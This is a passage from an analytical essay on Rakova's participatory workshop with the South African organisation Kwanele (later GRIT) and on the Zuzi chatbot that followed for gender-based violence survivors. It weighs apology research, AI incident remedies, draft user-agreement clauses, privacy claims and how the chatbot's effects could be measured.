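More recent evidence casts doubt on how much a written apology changes people's minds. In *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,115 people, using ten accounts of disappointing medical care adapted from Reddit. Some versions included a one-sentence apology that expressed remorse, accepted responsibility or offered to repair the damage. None of these apologies significantly affected whether people said they would sue, while the physical and emotional damage did. Participants were imagining a case involving a parent,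 and a meeting with the doctor might have moved them more. For Kwanele, the result suggests that a short apology sent through the app would dissuade few users from making a claim and do little to repair the harm.

Rakova and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. In the case study, Rakova writes that disclosure isn't meant to avoid accountability. The 2023 paper adds that justice needs more than an apology, including material resources, legal frameworks, and processes and institutions that guarantee the harm won't happen again. This is right in principle, but the paper doesn't specify who must provide the resources or what a user can claim. Rakova and colleagues also don't draft a replacement for the clauses that limit a company's liability. If Kwanele kept such a clause and added mediation, a survivor could receive a sincere apology and still have no claim.

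Organisations' responses to past AI failures give little reason to leave remedies to their goodwill. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to help classify the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of cases, but people who were harmed received compensation in only 6%. Developers changed the system's design in 11% and withdrew a product or feature in 4%. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it probably misses private settlements and unpublicised repairs. The statements also include denials and excuses, so the share of cases with an apology must be lower than 51%.

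Xiao and colleagues sort responses to harm into acknowledgement, attribution of responsibility, remedy and reform. Most of the workshop's four-step process falls under acknowledgement, which is already the most common response. The feedback loops count as reform, because they could stop the chatbot from repeating a mistake. None of the three reporting proposals gives the user a specific remedy.

Kwanele depends on grants and may not be able to pay much compensation. It could still promise an urgent correction, practical help with any harm the wrong answer caused the user, and a referral to an independent lawyer. The agreement should also state that accepting an apology doesn't mean giving up a legal claim.

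## Rakova's lessons and the chatbot that followed

### What Rakova observed and what she hoped for

Rakova published lessons from the work with Kwanele in a case study, an essay, an academic paper and a set of draft contract clauses. Most of these lessons are recommendations for AI companies in general. Her observations of the workshop itself are in the Mozilla Foundation case study and are mainly a record of what each group discussed.

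She also writes that builders at the workshop "came to an understanding" that effective disclosure could help reduce algorithmic bias as part of transformative justice, an approach that tries to change the conditions behind a harm. She doesn't say which builders or whether they did anything differently afterwards. She hoped the groups' ideas would "directly translate to organizational practices, technical decisions, or legal safeguards". At Kwanele, a new practice might be to put one person in charge of answering complaints, and a legal safeguard might be a clause that preserves the user's right to sue. Rakova does not report that Kwanele adopted either.

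In *A New Framework for Coming to Terms with Algorithms*, an essay for Data & Society, Rakova (2023) calls "I agree to the terms of service" perhaps the most falsely given form of consent. The workshop was held because of this objection but did not test it.

In their 2023 paper in *Big Data & Society*, Rakova and colleagues call their proposals a step towards centring the experiences of people affected by chatbots, and they expect social, legal and institutional barriers to carrying them out. They see mutual learning as the main value of the five dimensions. They leave future research to adapt the dimensions to particular technologies, including large language models, although Kwanele was building its chatbot with one.

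The paper's strongest claim about results is that Kwanele "now has taken steps towards a practical implementation". It does not describe these steps, which could be anything from a redesigned consent screen to a planning meeting. In her workshop abstract from the same year, Rakova writes that Kwanele "derived practical strategies" by working with the framework, and hopes for "real world systems change". But the only strategies she lists are the five themes of the discussion.

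### The draft clauses

Rakova gives the most practical advice in *Engaging on Responsible AI terms*, her October 2023 post for Stanford's CodeX centre. She recommends that companies explain their use of AI and data in context, let users challenge the system under outside oversight, and involve users in writing the agreement. She does not name Kwanele in the post. She refined the recommendations through work with several communities and companies, including a workshop at Mozilla's Responsible AI Challenge, so they don't come from the Kwanele workshop alone.

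For the first recommendation, she borrows from a reporting template by Jordan Famularo. Companies that followed the template would disclose how long they keep each type of user information and how they respond when governments or private parties request it. A survivor would need to know about both kinds of request, since the police or her abuser's lawyer might want her messages.

The second recommendation comes with a clause that would have an independent forum verify and review users' reports of harm. Rakova also drafts the liability clause that was missing from the 2023 paper. It exempts the company from liability for indirect and similar losses only "to the extent that there is no demonstrable harm". This is better for users than a blanket exclusion, but someone still has to demonstrate the harm. A woman who deleted her chat so that her partner couldn't read it might not be able to.

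Her clause on disputes could leave users worse off because it sends "any dispute or claim" to arbitration or mediation. In arbitration, a private decision-maker usually gives a binding ruling, and the user may lose the chance to go to court. A survivor who agreed to the clause before she had a complaint would be accepting the kind of term that Rakova and colleagues criticise elsewhere. Mediation would be much safer for her if she could choose it after the harm and still go to court.

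### How much the workshop can show

The evidence from Kwanele comes from a single workshop, where 15 participants split into five groups. An average of three people discussed each dimension for one hour. Rakova and colleagues write that the discussions "converged" on the five proposals, and they describe no disagreement. That absence is surprising because the framework treats conflict as useful, and especially because one group discussed sharing data with the police. A policymaker who wants more prosecutions and a sex worker who fears arrest would probably want different rules for this.

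The paper's list of participant groups does not include survivors. Some of the experts may have been survivors, and the authors say they wanted to work with "marginalized practitioners". But a survivor who attends as a professional adviser may not feel free to speak from her own experience, and readers can't tell whether anyone did. The workshop also fell short of co-constitution as the framework defines it, because participants did not draft an agreement and the authors mention no payment.

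The researchers did not measure outcomes, such as whether users understand a scenario better than a consent box or whether a complaint made through the proposed route would reach a developer. The proposals may well be good, but the only support for them is the judgement of the people who took part.

Rakova and colleagues themselves warn of "participation-washing", a term they take from earlier critics of participatory design, who use it for consultation that exploits participants and hides who is responsible for the result. A critic could apply the term to this project, because the researchers gained a publication and Kwanele gained a link with responsible AI, but no user is known to have benefited.

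I would not be fair to press the charge very far, however.

Rakova and colleagues call the workshop exploratory and state who attended, so they don't present the experts' views as those of survivors. Kwanele also asked for outside criticism while it could still change the design. The charge would be much stronger if Kwanele had used the workshop as proof that its users had agreed to something. Later sessions with the chatbot's intended users are a better test, because some of those sessions led to changes in the product.

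### From a prize to Zuzi

Kwanele launched its mobile app in November 2022, around the time of the workshop. In 2023 the planned chatbot won second prize, worth $30,000, in Mozilla's Responsible AI Challenge, a competition for developers of trustworthy AI. Tima credited Mozilla's support in general, not the TwSw workshop, when she told Mozilla that it had been "the catalyst in my AI journey".

Grand Challenges, a grant programme associated with the Gates Foundation, awarded a larger sum, $99,998. Kwanele planned to use the money to connect GPT-4 to WhatsApp and Facebook, hold training events in communities, and run focus groups, workshops and interviews that would help it design the chatbot and build its datasets.

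The chatbot was already called Zuzi when the organisation became GRIT. Tima's team chose the name GRIT in 2024 to reflect the strength of survivors in the justice system, according to *Leveraging technology for seamless communication*. On 26 July that year, GRIT demonstrated the chatbot at the University of Cape Town. Ronel Koekemoer, GRIT's operations manager, asked the audience to try it and say what it got wrong, whether it was too slow and whether its replies were clunky (Julius, 2024, *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students*).

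Koekemoer also said GRIT based Zuzi's personality on workshops around the country. GRIT asked participants whether they would rather talk to a robot or a person, and to a man, a woman or someone non-binary. They preferred a friendly social worker or auntie, so GRIT designed Zuzi to be like one.

Sex workers influenced which topics Zuzi covers. At a workshop that Gender Links' *SA* describes, they said they feared the procedure and being judged for their work, so they put off seeking an abortion, sometimes until it was too late to have one safely. They disagreed about whether Zuzi should discuss abortions at home, but most thought it could make services easier to reach. GRIT then collected more data with teams of sex workers in three provinces.

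About 15 women met in late January 2025 to work on an update of the app, according to The Star's *Tech against trauma* (2025). One was a 35-year-old sex worker who asked to be called Peaches. In The Star's *AI app offers a lifeline for South Africa’s abused women* (2025), she says that police officers had violated her. For a user like her, a chatbot that directs users to the police by default would be useless or harmful. GRIT showed Zuzi at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

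Zuzi's launch date is unclear. Gender Links describes a test version that GRIT planned to release fully in mid-2025. Paris Peace Forum's *Zuzi AI* (2025) lists it as already running on WhatsApp, Facebook and the web, and reports that more than 2,000 people helped create it. But in November 2025, the BBC reported that GRIT was about to add Zuzi to its app. GRIT had probably been testing Zuzi on other platforms before then.

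### Users and uses

The published user figures are for the app, which people can use without talking to Zuzi. In July 2024, Koekemoer said that subscriptions had risen from 700 to nearly 3,000 in two days after a TikTok video went viral. Gender Links later reported more than 10,000 users, and GRIT told the BBC in November 2025 that it had 13,000. GRIT also reported about 10,000 requests for help that September. That would be very heavy use for an app with 13,000 users, and the BBC does not explain what GRIT counts as a request.

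Zuzi also attracted people it was not mainly built for. During testing, some men asked it for help with the anger they directed at their partners, and others told it that they were victims themselves. The workshop's discussion questions had covered unintended users, but a man who wants to stop hurting his partner is a difficult case, because helpful advice might prevent violence but a reply that sympathises too readily could give him an excuse.

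By 2026 Zuzi was answering questions about reproductive health as well as violence. In *Bots and Barriers*, a post for the Safe Abortion Action Fund, Koekemoer (2026) describes her research for a dataset on abortion services. The fund supports the work. She visited one facility with no sign above the door and a private hospital where the lift button for the right floor said "Parking". GRIT had expected to translate official information into local languages, but found that the information online was outdated, and both too simple and too technical.

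Users ask Zuzi whether abortion is legal, what to do when a provider refuses them and how to prove that they deserve care. A wrong answer can be as serious as one about a protection order, because a woman who believes it may miss the legal time limit for an abortion. Koekemoer calls Zuzi a stopgap and says it can't replace human care. GRIT is developing it with sex workers, rural communities, pupils at underserved schools and Deaf first responders to gender-based violence.

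This participation is much broader than the TwSw workshop's, and it has shaped Zuzi's personality, language and subject matter. But none of these accounts describes users deciding how long GRIT keeps their data or what GRIT owes them after a mistake.

### The five proposals and what GRIT promises

GRIT's App Store listing and published accounts of Zuzi allow a rough comparison of the chatbot with the workshop's proposals. These sources are promotional texts and news reports, so GRIT's terms of use and privacy policy may contain details they omit. Nakana's *AI chatbot Zuzi helps GBV survivors* is especially useful on how Zuzi responds to a user in crisis, as is Trialogue Knowledge Hub's *Gender responsive monitoring and evaluation in feminist tech spaces* on how GRIT evaluates the chatbot.

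In the table, "not found" means GRIT describes a related feature but not the proposed one. "No public information" means these sources do not cover the subject.

| Workshop proposal | Result | What the public descriptions show |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual scenarios in place of yes/no consent | No public information | GRIT tells users that they control who sees their information, but does not describe how it asks for consent. |
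| Clear escalation paths | Partly found | A user can ask Zuzi for a human and reach a live person, according to Nakana. There is no mention of a route for complaints about Zuzi's answers. |
| Confirmation, recognition, acknowledgement and follow-up | Not found | GRIT offers a tool for reporting officials and service providers who abuse their power. It does not mention one for errors by the chatbot, or explain who replies to a report. |
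| Compassion-centred interface that promotes transparency and self-care | Partly found | Zuzi has the manner of a friendly aunt, and GRIT describes the design as trauma-informed. It does not mention self-care reminders or warnings about who may read a chat. |
| Feedback loops between product teams and frontline workers | Partly found | GRIT's evaluation of Zuzi grew out of its WhatsApp support line, according to Trialogue Knowledge Hub. How support staff report a wrong answer to the developers is unclear. |

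None of these sources links any feature to the TwSw workshop, and some features more likely came from elsewhere. The aunt came from GRIT's own workshops, and Kwanele's staff were supporting survivors on WhatsApp before they had a chatbot.

GRIT tells users in the listing that their conversations with Zuzi "remain completely confidential", but this promise needs more explanation. Tima told Trialogue Knowledge Hub that her team looks at the content of conversations, as well as emotional tone, repeated questions and the points where people go silent. Both statements could be true if the team sees only anonymised text. The app's developer states that it does not link any location, contact details or user content it collects to the user's identity.

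Even so, a survivor who reads "completely confidential" would probably not expect anyone to study her tone. An account of abuse can also identify her even without her name. GRIT does not say in the listing which company's language model processes her messages. Under Rakova's recommendation on disclosure, GRIT would explain all this inside the chat before the user describes what happened to her.

In 2024 Koekemoer said that GRIT would store users' evidence in its evidence vault for up to ten years. GRIT does not say in its public descriptions of the vault who would look after the evidence if the funding ended sooner.

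### Measuring whether a chatbot helps

GRIT has published little about whether Zuzi improves users' lives. The app averages 4.9 out of 5 in the App Store, but from only eight ratings. Tima says that her team avoids "vanity metrics" and asks how survivors' search for support changes when they have a tool they can confide in. For one woman, progress might mean applying for a protection order, and for another, talking to a relative after years of silence. This view of recovery is sensible, but some of GRIT's indicators are hard to interpret. For example, a user may stop replying because she has found her answer, has given up on Zuzi or has heard her partner come home.

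*Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes* (De Filippo, Bellatin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that measured the effect of another South African chatbot, ChattyCuz, on partner violence. The trial recruited 19,643 young women through Facebook and randomly assigned them to different versions of the chatbot or to a control group. Three months later, 56% of those assigned to a game-like version reported violence by a partner in the past month, compared with 62% of the control group. A version that told a story through voice notes had no effect on violence.

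The result doesn't apply to Zuzi, because ChattyCuz followed a script and taught relationship skills, whereas Zuzi composes its own answers for people who may already be in danger. The trial also relied on women's self-reports, and about 41% of the women had dropped out by the time the researchers measured attitudes, a few days after the start. GRIT could not ethically deny survivors help to create a control group, but it could randomly show users one of two consent screens and then ask them who can read their messages.
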